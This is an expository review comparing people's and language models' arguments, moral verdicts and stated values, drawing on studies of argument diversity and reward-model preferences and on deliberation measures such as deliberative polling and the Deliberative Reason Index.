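In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison of arguments by people and by models. The human essays come from 195 debates in the New York Times series Room for Debate (1,039 essays, typically about 350 words) and 61 forums in the magazine Boston Review (448 essays, typically about 1,150 words). They left out questions whose answers change quickly, because the models would be writing with later knowledge than the people had.

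Five models from different companies answered the same questions: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7. They wrote 23,381 essays under three kinds of prompt:

- A plain prompt contained the question and brief instructions for a public essay. For the Times debates, each model answered separately as many times as there were human writers.
- A diversity prompt asked for a whole set of essays at once, with stances, central claims and supporting arguments as varied as possible.
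- A position-guided prompt described one of the human writers, giving the writer's main argument, tone and anonymised background, and asked for an essay from that perspective.

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, extracted one main argument and several supporting reasons from each essay. It then labelled pairs of statements from the same debate as equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. Equivalent and strongly overlapping pairs count as matches. When two human annotators judged whether 100 pairs of main arguments matched, the model agreed with each of them on 93% of pairs, and they agreed with each other on 90%.

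An argument is unique if it matches no other in its group. Large groups offer more chances of a match, so the researchers calculate how many arguments would be unique in samples of the same size. For a group G and a sample of m arguments, the unique rate is

U_m(G) = (1 / |G|) × Σ [ C(|G| − 1 − d_i, m − 1) / C(|G| − 1, m − 1) ]

where |G| is the number of arguments in the group, d_i is the number of others that match argument i, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction in square brackets is the chance that a random sample containing argument i contains nothing that matches it.

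Suppose eight people write about library fines. Four use the poverty argument for abolition, two use the price argument for abolition, and two defend the fines, each with a different argument. For samples of five:

| Argument | Essays | Matches for each essay | Chance of being unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abolish (poverty) | 4 | 3 | C(4, 4) / C(7, 4) = 1/35, or 3% |
| Abolish (price) | 2 | 1 | C(6, 4) / C(7, 4) = 15/35, or 43% |
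| Keep (poverty) | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Keep (price) | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The average over the eight essays is 37%. Without the adjustment for sample size, only two of the eight, or 25%, would count as unique. For main arguments, Kim and colleagues use samples of five, or fewer if a debate had fewer human writers.

### Stances, main arguments and supporting reasons

With the plain prompt, the gap between people and models is much larger for arguments than for stances:

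| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Essays supporting the proposition (97 two-sided Times debates) | 49.7% | 56.1% |
| Essays opposing it | 43.1% | 34.5% |
| Essays taking a strong stance either way | 76.1% | 63.4% |
| Unique main arguments, Times | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Unique main arguments, Boston Review | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Unique supporting reasons under the same main argument, Times | 41.0% | 9.1% |
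| Unique supporting reasons within each group's most common main argument, Boston Review | 42.2% | 16.3% |

In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued that people should keep up essential hygiene but stop pursuing the sterility that marketing and social anxiety encourage. Two of the nine human writers made the same argument. Others wrote that standards of hygiene differ between cultures, that religious purification is a search for the sacred, or that rigid suburban order is futile because life is messy.

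The table suggests that models lose the human range of reasons, but it doesn't show whether they keep the range of conclusions within each debate, because the stance figures pool essays from all 97 debates. If every model supported the proposition in 54 debates, opposed it in 34 and stayed neutral in nine, the pooled figures would look about the same, but each debate would have only one conclusion. The results for main arguments suggest that models often do agree in roughly this way. The labelling rules never let opposing positions match, so two models with matching main arguments are on the same side. The five models could still split into groups of two and three, but a view held by only one model would count as unique, and unique views were rare.

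The two measures also treat repeated answers differently. The stance figures include every essay, whereas the 3.4% is based on one representative argument per model, taken from the largest cluster of that model's answers. If a model made an unusual argument in one essay out of five, the 3.4% would not reflect it. The 3.4% therefore shows that different models' most common arguments are nearly the same, but it overstates how uniform all their essays are.

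A main argument is the central claim of an essay in one sentence, and it often combines a verdict with a proposal or an explanation. The labelling instructions include an invented question about reducing traffic on a main street. One answer is to build bus and bike lanes, and the other is to raise parking charges and pay for a shuttle. These share a goal but have different central proposals, so they overlap only weakly and count as distinct. Two essays that propose abolishing library fines for different reasons are harder to classify. The shared proposal suggests a match, but the instructions also list different central reasons as a sign of weak overlap. The fall from 65.3% to 3.4% therefore combines lost conclusions, proposals and reasons in unknown proportions.

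The figures for supporting reasons come closer to measuring differences in reasons alone. Kim and colleagues compared the reasons in 62 human and 80 model essays from 16 Times debates in which at least three people and all five models shared a main argument. Because the essays being compared share a main argument, the gap between 41.0% and 9.1% can't come from different conclusions. Its size depends on how strict the judge is. If only equivalent statements count as matches, the rates are 94.9% and 60.6%. The models' shared reasons tended to be general, such as the need to make crime laboratories independent of the police, while people more often gave specific ones, such as what Hurricane Sandy revealed about flood protection.

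These 16 debates are a selective sample, since they are the ones where models and people had already converged. A further test avoids that problem, and also avoids representative essays. In 26 two-sided debates, the researchers took essays that strongly supported or strongly opposed the proposition, including one from each model on each side. For every pair of essays they calculated the average share of reasons in one that matched a reason in the other:

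| Pairs of essays | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Both support the proposition | 40.5% | 66.3% |
| Both oppose it | 35.0% | 60.0% |
| One on each side | 6.5% | 12.7% |

This comparison is the study's best evidence that models give a narrower range of reasons for the same conclusion, because it holds only the side taken constant. The range was narrower even though the model essays came from the diversity prompt. Still, a high overlap shows that models repeat one another's reasons, but it doesn't show which human reasons are missing.

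In the last row, models also reuse reasons across sides more often than people do. In a debate about allowing doping in sport, an essay in favour argued that the current rules benefit rich athletes who can afford drugs that evade the tests, while an essay against argued that legal doping would benefit rich countries with better drugs. As with the price argument about library fines, a similar observation can support either conclusion.

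### What asking for variety recovers

Models can produce many of the missing arguments when asked. With the diversity prompt, between 45% (GPT) and 82% (Gemini) of a model's own main arguments were unique. Support for the proposition in two-sided debates fell to 49.6%, almost exactly the human figure, though the models still took strong stances less often than people.

A varied set of essays can still miss arguments that people made. Kim and colleagues grouped the human main arguments in each Times debate and checked how many groups a model matched. A typical model matched 50–55%. All five together matched 73.9%, including 98.1% of the arguments that several writers had made and 67.8% of those that only one had made. Some of this difference may arise because an argument with several human versions is easier to match. The figures imply that about four in five human arguments had only one writer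 each, so the 67.8% rate applies to most of them.

About two thirds of the one-off arguments fit the pattern of default collapse, in which a model can produce an argument but doesn't unless asked. The other third may be beyond the models or may need more attempts. Recovering the two thirds took five models, each writing as many essays as there were human writers, and a user would also have to recognise the useful arguments. Between 40% and 52% of a model's varied main arguments matched nothing any human writer had said. The study measures variety, not quality, so some of these may be good arguments that the writers overlooked.

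Giving a model a person's point of view helped less with supporting reasons. When five models wrote on behalf of the same person, only 6.8% of their reasons were unique. When one model wrote on behalf of different people who shared a main argument, 18.4% of its reasons were unique, compared with 41.0% for the people themselves. With the diversity prompt, the share was slightly higher, at 22.9%.

### Whether evaluators prefer common arguments

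Research on typicality bias suggests that annotators favour familiar text, but not that they mark down unusual arguments. Kim and colleagues tested whether six automatic evaluators do so. Two are general reward models (Skywork-Reward-V2 and ArmoRM), one is a reward model for creative writing, and three use a language model as a judge (MT-Bench, WildBench and the argument-quality test). In 102 debates, the researchers compared essays whose main argument appeared in at least one other essay with essays whose main argument was unique. The table shows the share of debates in which the essays with shared arguments won most of these comparisons.

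| Evaluator | Among human essays | Among model essays |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 74.7% | 72.3% |
| ArmoRM | 67.0% | 66.3% |
| MT-Bench | 64.3% | 69.4% |
| WildBench | 70.3% | 64.0% |
| Argument quality | 62.0% | 63.7% |
| Creative writing | 59.3% | 61.8% |

All six favoured common arguments, and only the 59.3% result could easily be due to chance. Writers with common arguments might also write better prose, so the researchers had the two general reward models score only one-sentence summaries of the arguments. Both models still favoured common arguments, in 73.6% and 68.4% of debates when the arguments came from humans. One model wrote all the summaries, so differences in style can't explain much of this preference.

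The preference for common arguments might reflect a difference in quality, since arguments that several people make may be better on average or answer the question more directly. An evaluator that penalised the essay on religious purification could have done so because the essay was less relevant. The judge of argument quality also preferred common arguments. The comparison includes essays with different conclusions, so it doesn't show that reward models penalise an unusual reason for a popular conclusion. Testing that would require pairs of essays with the same verdict and equally good arguments, one common and one rare. The win rates also don't measure the size of the gaps in reward, which determine how much optimisation would suppress the rarer argument.

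The reward models had a separate preference for the way language models write. When a human essay and a model essay had equivalent main arguments, Skywork and ArmoRM favoured the model's essay in every debate. Training against such a reward model could therefore change how a language model develops an argument, even if the main claim stays the same.

### Invited writers, model labels and the missing base model

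The human essays may be unusually varied, because editors invited the writers and presumably wanted different views. The homeschooling counts from Bar-Haim and colleagues provide a rough check, since they come from ordinary contributors. If we treat each match in that table as one argument, samples of five drawn from both sides have a unique rate of about 58%, not far below the 65.3% for the Times writers. The rate is only about 24% for samples drawn from the arguments for a ban, where most contributors mentioned social skills. These counts cover one topic with a coarse list of key points, and the project that collected the arguments asked people to write for both sides. But they suggest that ordinary people also vary a good deal, and that much of the variety comes from their being on different sides.

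Gemini 3 Flash did nearly all the labelling, including on essays by another Gemini model. If it tends to count new wording as a new argument, as models did in the test by Nie and colleagues, it would overstate the variety of the group whose wording varies more, which is probably the human group. Its agreement with human annotators makes this less of a concern for main arguments. The researchers checked the extraction of supporting reasons by hand, but their 100-pair test of matching covered only main arguments.

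Memorisation is less likely to explain the gap. Some of the older debates could have been in the models' training data, but the gap persisted in the six most recent Boston Review forums, where 84.0% of human main arguments were unique, compared with 35.6% of the models'. Gemini is the only model whose stated training data ends before all six forums.

Kim and colleagues tested only finished assistants, not their base models. This is the study's most important limit as evidence about preference training, because it can't show which stage of training narrowed the arguments or whether the base models would have matched the human range. In Olmo 3, most of the loss of variety on contested prompts happened during supervised fine-tuning.

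An older experiment partly fills this gap. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023), 38 writers produced 300 short opinion essays, a third alone, a third with suggestions from the base model GPT-3, and a third with suggestions from the feedback-tuned InstructGPT. Writers accepted about 70% of the suggestions from either model, and each model contributed roughly a third of the text. Another model summarised every essay as a list of key points. At one setting of the software used to group these points, 94.1% were distinct in essays written alone, 92.7% with GPT-3 and 87.7% with InstructGPT. The drop with InstructGPT was statistically significant at every setting, but the drop with GPT-3 was not.

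Tuning therefore seems to have reduced the variety of points, at least in models of that generation. But the software grouped key points by shared wording, so some of the drop could come from repeated phrases rather than repeated reasons. The standard InstructGPT recipe also includes supervised fine-tuning before preference training, and the experiment didn't test a model from between the two stages, so it can't separate their effects.

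## Moral verdicts that match and grounds that differ

A conclusion is easier to separate from its reasons in a moral judgement than in the main argument of an essay. The verdict can be as short as "acceptable" or "wrong", and the reasons fall into a manageable number of categories, such as harm, unfairness or a broken promise. Researchers can therefore count verdicts and reasons separately for the same case, but few tests of models do so. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object that existing evaluations focus on whether models match human judgements.

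### Verdicts on everyday dilemmas

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) takes its dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did, and strangers judge whether they were in the wrong and explain why in their own words. One poster, for example, had declined to pay for a brother's graduate school. The researchers collected posts from the second half of 2024 and used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite them without the forum's jargon. They kept only the 7.2% that the model no longer identified as coming from the forum, which left 1,618 dilemmas with about 32 human judgements each.

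The researchers put each dilemma to ten models, once for every human judgement it had received, and compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts. The best GPT models differed from people by about 25 percentage points on average, and a council that mixed answers from all ten models differed by 22. Agreement was good where at least 90% of people gave the same verdict. Where people split almost evenly, the council's gap rose to about 30 points, as if it gave one verdict 80% of the time when people split 50–50.

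Part of this trend is arithmetic, because a model that always gave the majority verdict would be off by 5 points when 95% of people agree and by 45 points when 55% do. The growing gap therefore shows that the models' verdicts are one-sided, but not that the models misidentify the majority view. The result is consistent with a loss of minority conclusions, but it would be stronger evidence of one if the models' dominant verdict were clearly the majority's. In the preprint, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) report that the models usually answered "acceptable" on divided dilemmas, but the two versions of the paper differ on which verdict was more common among commenters.

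### Values in the explanations

To compare grounds, Russo and colleagues ran every explanation through Value Kaleidoscope, a language model that lists the moral values a text appeals to. It produced 3,783 different phrases, many nearly identical. Clustering software and GPT-4o-mini sorted the phrases into groups, and five people merged and corrected the groups until 60 values remained. Four of the five reached the same list.

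| Share of all value mentions | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 5.5% | 22.3% |
| Care | 3.9% | 12.7% |
| Well-being | 2.2% | 10.9% |
| Compassion | 4.5% | 6.6% |
| Each group's own ten most common values | 35.2% | 81.6% |
| Average for each of the other fifty | 1.3% | 0.4% |

Nine of the ten most common values are the same for people and models, but the models don't simply exaggerate people's favourites. Well-being is five times as common among the models as among people, while compassion, people's second most common value, is only about one and a half times as common.

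These percentages pool all the dilemmas. The gap in variety of values is smaller within a single dilemma, which matters more to a reader with one problem. The entropy of values in a dilemma averaged 0.57 of its maximum for people and 0.46 for models. If the maximum is the entropy of 60 equally common values, people drew on the equivalent of about ten equally common values per dilemma, and models on six or seven. Much of the pooled concentration therefore probably comes from models bringing up autonomy and care whatever the dilemma, while people vary their grounds more from case to case.

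Even this measure doesn't isolate minority reasons, because it combines the values of people who approved and people who disapproved. A model that gives only one verdict may therefore also show fewer values. The mix of two verdicts can add at most one bit to the variety of values, and the gap between 0.57 and 0.46 is about 0.65 bits on the same assumption. On an evenly divided dilemma, the loss of minority conclusions alone could explain a gap of that size. It can explain less where at least 90% of people agreed, because the mix of verdicts then adds less than half a bit. People's explanations were still more varied than models' on those dilemmas, which is the study's best sign that models give fewer reasons for a shared conclusion.

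### Putting values back

Russo and colleagues also tried to restore the missing variety. For each answer, they drew a set of values from those people had used on the same topic and told the model to judge the dilemma by them. The share of the ten most common values fell from 81.6% to 51.3%, and the entropy within a dilemma rose to 0.52. Since the models could use the rarer values when told to, the fact that they usually leave them out looks more like default collapse than inability.

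The average distance between the models' verdicts and the human verdicts also fell, from 22 points to 8, although the prompts contained no verdicts. Supplying less common reasons seems to have brought back less common conclusions. On the dilemmas that divided people most, the gap fell from 31 points to 5, but tossing a coin for every judgement would have given a gap of roughly 8. This improvement shows that the verdicts became more mixed, but not that they reflect the reasons people disagree.

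Models can vary their moral verdicts without varying their reasons. In *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025), 13 open-weight models often changed their verdict when the language of the question changed. Their reasoning changed much less, and utilitarian arguments dominated in five of the six languages.

### The same verdict on different principles

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to choose the grounds for their moral verdicts from a fixed list. They selected 500 short items from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral questions, and three annotators from a pool of five judged each one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict on 88–89% of items, about as often as two annotators agreed with each other (88%).

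For everyday actions that they considered wrong, annotators and models ticked one or more of ten principles: harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping, justice, reparation, beneficence, gratitude, self-improvement, freedom and respect. To compare two lists of principles, the researchers used the Jaccard overlap:

overlap = principles on both lists / principles on at least one list

Suppose that an annotator and a model both condemn an action and give these grounds:

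- Annotator: harm, promise-keeping
- Model: harm, respect

They share one principle out of three, so the overlap is 0.33. Identical lists score 1, and lists with nothing in common score 0.

The table also covers items in which someone offers an excuse for not doing a duty and items in which someone claims to deserve something. The first two rows give the Jaccard overlap, and the last two give the share of pairs that chose the same single category.

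| Grounds compared | Two people | Two frontier models | Two open models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday actions, principles | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Excuses, principles | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Excuses, main ground | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Claims of desert, main ground | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

On everyday actions, a model's principles overlap with a person's almost as much as another person's do (0.35 against 0.42). The frontier models are notably similar to one another, even though they come from three companies. Respondents named principles only for actions they condemned, so the verdict is nearly constant in this row if the researchers excluded pairs who disagreed about it.

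If the models always gave the most common human reason, they would match people better than people match one another. Suppose 70% of people give one reason and 30% another. Two people chosen at random give the same reason 58% of the time, but a model that always gives the common reason matches a random person 70% of the time. In every row, though, models match people less well than people match one another. The weaker open models may lower these figures, since the researchers pooled them with the frontier models. But the frontier models' own choices also suggest that they favour different reasons than people do.

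In the clearest case, a driver asked about paying at a toll booth replies, "No because I stole this car." All three annotators and all seven models rejected the excuse. Two of the annotators labeled it irrelevant, because stealing a car has no bearing on whether the driver owes the toll, while every model labeled it morally wrong. Across all the excuses, annotators chose "irrelevant" most often (38%), while the frontier models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. When annotators named a principle for these items, it was most often promise-keeping (27%), which the models named far less.

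These are common human reasons, so the models' neglect of them is not a loss of minority reasons. On everyday actions, the frontier models even relied less than people on the most common principle, harm (35% of mentions against 41%), and more on respect (26% against 18%). Machidon and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that models can match people's verdicts while giving different grounds, but much weaker evidence that the rarest grounds disappear first.

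### Rating motives instead of naming them

A respondent who names one ground may have noticed others. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) avoids this problem by having every respondent rate the same four motives. People and five models read about a physician who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it. In the comparison sample of 125 people, reporting raised ratings of the physician's moral character by 1.2 points on a six-point scale, and every model also judged the physician more favourably for reporting.

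People and the models attributed different motives to a physician who reported the fraud. People rated this physician 0.7 points more hostile to colleagues than one who kept quiet, but no keener to help others. All five models rated the physician who reported it as keener to help, by 0.7 to 3.5 points, and showed no consistent difference in hostility. So the models reproduced people's approval but little of the suspicion that went with it. These averages can't show whether the suspicion came from a few people or most of them.

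### From a difference to a loss

The number of people and models affects these comparisons. Russo and colleagues compared about 32 different commenters with a handful of models answering repeatedly. One person who answered 32 times would also repeat favourite values, so the models' narrower range of values needn't come from training. Commenters may also avoid repeating what others have written, which would make the human explanations more varied. The models' narrowness still matters to users, because one chatbot may answer questions that would otherwise go to many people. Machidon and colleagues' comparison is instead likely to understate human variety, because three annotators per item will usually miss a rare ground, and theirs share a broadly Central European background.

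Fixed categories can hide differences in people's reasons, as labels can. Two people who tick "harm" may have different victims in mind. A longer list of values isn't always safer, because Value Kaleidoscope may make more mistakes on informal Reddit comments than on tidy model prose, which would spread the human explanations over more values.

The stated grounds may also have had little connection to the verdict. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) sorted the answers of 13 models to six classic dilemmas by Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment to universal principles. About 86% of the answers used the language of the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% for human adults. Some models argued from high principle but chose an action that better fitted a lower stage.

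Neither Russo and colleagues nor Machidon and colleagues tested a model before and after preference training. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from different companies weigh moral concerns differently. This is consistent with an effect of fine-tuning or preference training, though the paper's author does not make a strong claim.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models through training but measured only their conclusions. They asked 550 questions on contested topics and classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning on chatbot conversations raised one Llama model's share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Preference training on a standard dataset usually had a smaller effect. On immigration, abortion and climate change,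 DPO changed the share of answers taking any given stance by at most 13 points, although another method changed one by 27. The researchers attribute the small changes to the datasets, in which preferred and rejected responses take nearly the same stances and so provide little signal for shifting the model's.

Something similar seems to hold for values. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) combined four public preference datasets and used a language model to find pairs in which only one response expressed a given value. For 13 of the 15 values counted, including empathy, honesty, fairness and justice, the response that expressed the value was preferred in 45% to 52% of pairs. Responses that expressed the other two, deception and violence, were preferred less often. Human checkers confirmed only about 77% of the value labels, and labelling errors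 push the percentages towards 50%. An average over many prompts can also hide a strong preference on one kind of question.

Russo and colleagues tested preferences more directly by asking 100 people to compare ordinary explanations with ones that combined several sets of human values. Participants rated the combined explanations as reflecting more perspectives, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. They preferred the combined explanations in 51.6% of 500 comparisons, too close to an even split to show whether votes would protect or remove the extra values.

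## What deliberation does to reasons and to conclusions

Most people in the studies described so far gave their verdicts and reasons individually. A court, a jury or a citizens' assembly has to combine its members' views into one decision, and the members can change one another's minds first.

### Voting on premises or on the conclusion

Suppose three judges have to decide whether a defendant owes damages. Under the law, the defendant owes them if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

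| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the defendant break it? | Does the defendant owe damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of the judges accepts each premise, and the premises together imply that the defendant owes damages, but a majority rejects that conclusion. None of them has reasoned badly. The defendant pays if the court votes on the premises and draws the conclusion from them, but not if it votes on the conclusion directly.

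Legal scholars noticed this problem in real courts, and its general version is known as the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that when propositions are logically connected, as they are here, any voting rule that treats all members equally and all propositions alike will sometimes turn consistent individual views into an incomplete or inconsistent collective view.

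Judges B and C reach the majority conclusion for different reasons, each held by only one judge, so the conclusion rests only on minority reasons. If the court voted on the premises, it would reject both reasons and reverse the conclusion. Voting directly on the conclusion preserves it but leaves the court without a reason that most of its members share.

Pairwise preference data resemble a vote on the conclusion. Suppose a response argues for abolishing library fines because they keep poor families away and that matters more than getting books back on time. One annotator accepts both premises, one accepts only the first, and one accepts only the second. Two of the three will probably prefer a response that defends the fines, so a reward model learns to score that response higher. Each premise of the losing argument has majority support, but the votes would be the same if two annotators had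 rejected both premises.

CoVal, the OpenAI dataset described earlier, comes closer to a vote on premises because participants rated separate criteria as well as ranking whole responses. But the criteria cover what a good response should do, not whether an argument's premises are true.

### Deliberative polling

In the discursive dilemma, everyone's views are fixed. The political scientist James Fishkin designed deliberative polling in the late 1980s to find out how people's views change when they have time, information and other people to talk to.

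Organisers interview a random sample of the population and invite its members to an event that usually lasts a weekend. Participants receive briefing materials that set out competing arguments. They discuss the issue in small groups with trained moderators and choose questions for panels of experts or politicians who disagree with one another. At the end they fill in the same questionnaire as at the start. They answer in private and don't have to reach a joint verdict, which reduces the pressure to conform.

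About 300 people took part in the first such poll, on crime, held in Manchester in 1994. Fishkin's group reported that the share who agreed that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to prevent crime fell from 57% to 38%. The share who thought fewer people should go to prison rose from 29% to 44%.

The questionnaire recorded changes in both considerations, such as whether prison prevents crime, and conclusions, such as how many people should go to prison. But it could only record considerations that its writers thought to include. If it has no question about prisoners' children, a participant who turned against prison for their sake will look the same as one who turned against it because of the cost.

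Transcripts can fill part of this gap. Gerber, Bächtiger and colleagues (2018) coded discussions from Europolis, a deliberative poll with participants from across the European Union. Participants changed their opinions more often when the discussion contained more rational justification, which suggests that reasons had some influence on conclusions. However, the coding scheme, a version of the Discourse Quality Index, measures how fully speakers justify their positions and how respectfully they treat others, but not which reasons they give, so it can't show whether an unusual argument spread or disappeared.

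Some reasons may also have had weaker advocates. According to *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023), the Europolis study found that the least privileged participants, particularly those from Europe's periphery, were the least skilled deliberators. The skilled speakers did listen to them respectfully.

### Meta-consensus and the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI)

A discussion can be useful even if the participants still disagree at the end. John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer (2006) use the term meta-consensus for agreement on which considerations count, without agreement on what to do. Flechtner's (2025) master's thesis on measuring deliberation, *Automatic generation of DRI Statements*, sets out the three kinds of meta-consensus they distinguish.

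Residents who disagree about library fines have a normative meta-consensus if they all accept that access for poor families and the prompt return of books are legitimate values. They have an epistemic meta-consensus if they regard the same beliefs as credible, such as the belief that a fine works like a price, even if some think it is false. They have a preference meta-consensus if they agree on which options deserve consideration, such as abolishing, halving or keeping the fines. In a group with all three, people could reject the majority's conclusion or its reasons and the others would still take their view seriously.

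The Deliberative Reason Index is meant to measure how far a group has got towards this. Participants complete a two-part survey before the discussion and again after it. First they rate their agreement with about 20 to 40 statements from the public debate, including values and factual beliefs, which the index's developers call considerations. Then they rank a smaller number of policies, which the developers call preferences and which correspond to conclusions. In a citizens' jury about the Bloomfield Track, a road through a rainforest in Queensland, one consideration was that erosion from the road was permanently damaging coral reefs. The policies ranged from surfacing the road to closing it.

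For every pair of participants, researchers calculate how similar their answers are on considerations and, separately, how similar their rankings of policies are. Both calculations use Spearman's correlation (ρ), which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The index is

DRI = 1 − 2 × average over all pairs of |ρ(considerations) − ρ(preferences)|

It equals 1 if every pair agrees on preferences exactly as much as on considerations, and 0 if the average gap is 0.5. Niemeyer and Veri present the same calculation as a graph, plotting each pair as a point and measuring how far the points lie from the diagonal.

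Here are the rankings of two residents, Anna and Ben:

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Consideration: fines keep poor families away | 1 | 2 |
| Consideration: poor families lose most when books stay out | 2 | 1 |
| Consideration: a fine works like a price | 3 | 3 |
| Consideration: the library needs the income | 4 | 4 |
| Consideration: collecting fines wastes staff time | 5 | 5 |
| Option: abolish the fines | 1 | 3 |
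| Option: halve the fines | 2 | 2 |
| Option: keep the fines | 3 | 1 |
| Option: raise the fines | 4 | 4 |

Their correlation is 0.9 on considerations but 0.2 on options. The gap is 0.7, so the index for this pair is 1 − 2 × 0.7, or −0.4. They weigh the issue in almost the same way but draw different conclusions. The next table shows how the index would change if their views changed.

| | Considerations | Options | Index |
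|---|---|---|---|
| Anna and Ben at the start | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Ben now ranks halving the fines first and abolishing them second | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| They rank the options as at the start, but now weigh the considerations just as differently | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| They rank the options identically, but weigh the considerations differently | 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.6 |

Niemeyer and colleagues stress that the index does not measure consensus. In the example, Anna and Ben can score a perfect 1 while disagreeing about the fines as much as ever. A minority conclusion does not lower the score if the people who hold it also weigh the considerations differently.

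A minority reason lowers the score. Anna and Ben score lowest when they reach the same conclusion for different reasons, as happens when a judge writes a concurring opinion. If the eight residents who gave the minority reason in the original library vote switched to the common one, the index would probably rise.

This follows from the theory behind the index, in which people who agree on an action should also come to understand the issue in the same way. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has instead defended "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people agree on an outcome without agreeing on the reasons, as a good way for a divided society to make decisions.

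The survey also tests meta-consensus only indirectly, because it asks participants whether they agree with a statement, not whether they consider it a legitimate point for someone else to raise.

### Results from nineteen forums

Niemeyer and colleagues calculated the index for 19 forums, mostly groups of ordinary citizens in Western countries. It rose in 16 and fell in three, and taking part raised it by 0.113 on average. The table gives some of the results, along with those of a control group that completed the surveys without discussion.

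| Forum | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomfield Track, Queensland | −0.07 | 0.49 |
| Uppsala, group that worked out its own rules and had mindfulness training | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Uppsala, group briefed on the rules | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Uppsala, control group without discussion | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Fremantle bridge, Australia | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Australian Citizens' Parliament | 0.14 | 0.02 |

The Uppsala control group's score moved by 0.12 without any discussion, as much as the average effect, so a change of that size in a single forum of about 20 people may be noise. The overall pattern is stronger evidence, because if rises and falls were equally likely, 16 or more rises in 19 independent forums would occur only about once in 450 times. Some of the improvement may come from the information participants receive, which Niemeyer and colleagues found hard to separate from the effect of talking.

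Scores rose more in forums where participants spent time at the start getting to know one another and agreeing on how to talk, especially if the issue was complex. Longer forums did no better than shorter ones.

The scores also need care because there is more than one way to calculate them. The Bloomfield Track jury's starting score is −0.07 in the article and −0.02 in the chapter by Niemeyer and Veri. R-universe's *Methods for Deliberation Analysis* (2026), a software manual, lists both an original and an "adjusted" formula.

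In the Bloomfield Track jury, conclusions changed much more than considerations. The twelve jurors already agreed on much before they met, including the value of the rainforest and the reef. But campaigners on both sides had used misleading claims, and the jurors' preferences were polarised. According to Niemeyer and Veri, the jurors' views on the considerations barely moved, except where misinformation had affected those views. The jury went from favouring upgrading the road to favouring closing it by a strong majority. A few jurors still wanted more evidence before they would endorse closure.

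The index can also improve because a minority has left. In one forum on climate change, the most committed sceptics left when they realised that their views would not prevail, and the group's score then rose. The index was working as intended, since it measures the people who remain, but anyone who read only the score would mistake the loss of a minority conclusion for better reasoning.

### Whether discussion narrows the range of reasons

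Discussion might make a group's reasons more alike as well as its conclusions. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, analyzed survey data from 407 participants in twelve citizens' assemblies. The average distance between two participants' answers, across considerations and preferences together, fell by about 6% after deliberation, from 18.8 to 17.6.

On the three topics with separate figures, the average correlation between participants rose by 0.077 for considerations and by 0.104 for preferences, so people converged on both. Discussion seems to increase agreement on conclusions slightly more than agreement on reasons, although three topics are too few to establish a difference this small.

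Ratings can converge without any reasons disappearing. If one juror explains that a fine works like a price and all the others come to agree, their ratings converge because a minority reason has spread. Each person may also leave with more arguments than they brought, even if the group has no new ones. A survey with a fixed list of statements can't distinguish these possibilities from a loss of reasons. As Flechtner points out in the thesis, the index covers only what appears in the survey, so it misses any argument the designers left out, including one that a participant invents during the discussion.

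The risk of narrowing is greater in groups whose members think alike. *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) describes a day of discussions in Colorado on three political issues, after which liberal participants had moved further left and conservative ones further right. People in such groups mostly hear arguments for the side they already favour. Hidden-profile experiments show that groups also tend to dwell on information that everyone already has. Random sampling, balanced briefing materials and moderators are meant to counteract these tendencies. Fulay and Roy cite recent work in which even like-minded groups became less extreme when the discussion was suitably structured.

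### Groups of language models

Flechtner also gave the surveys to groups of five language models, which then discussed the same twelve topics and completed the surveys again. The models came from five companies and included GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Some groups had no discussion, some received a brief instruction to deliberate, and some received a longer one telling them to give reasons, consider other perspectives and avoid "premature consensus". Flechtner ran each combination five times, for a total of 1,980 runs.

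| | People | Models with the longer instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between participants before discussion | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| Change in that distance | −1.2 | +0.3 |
| Change in the Deliberative Reason Index | +0.099 | +0.029 |

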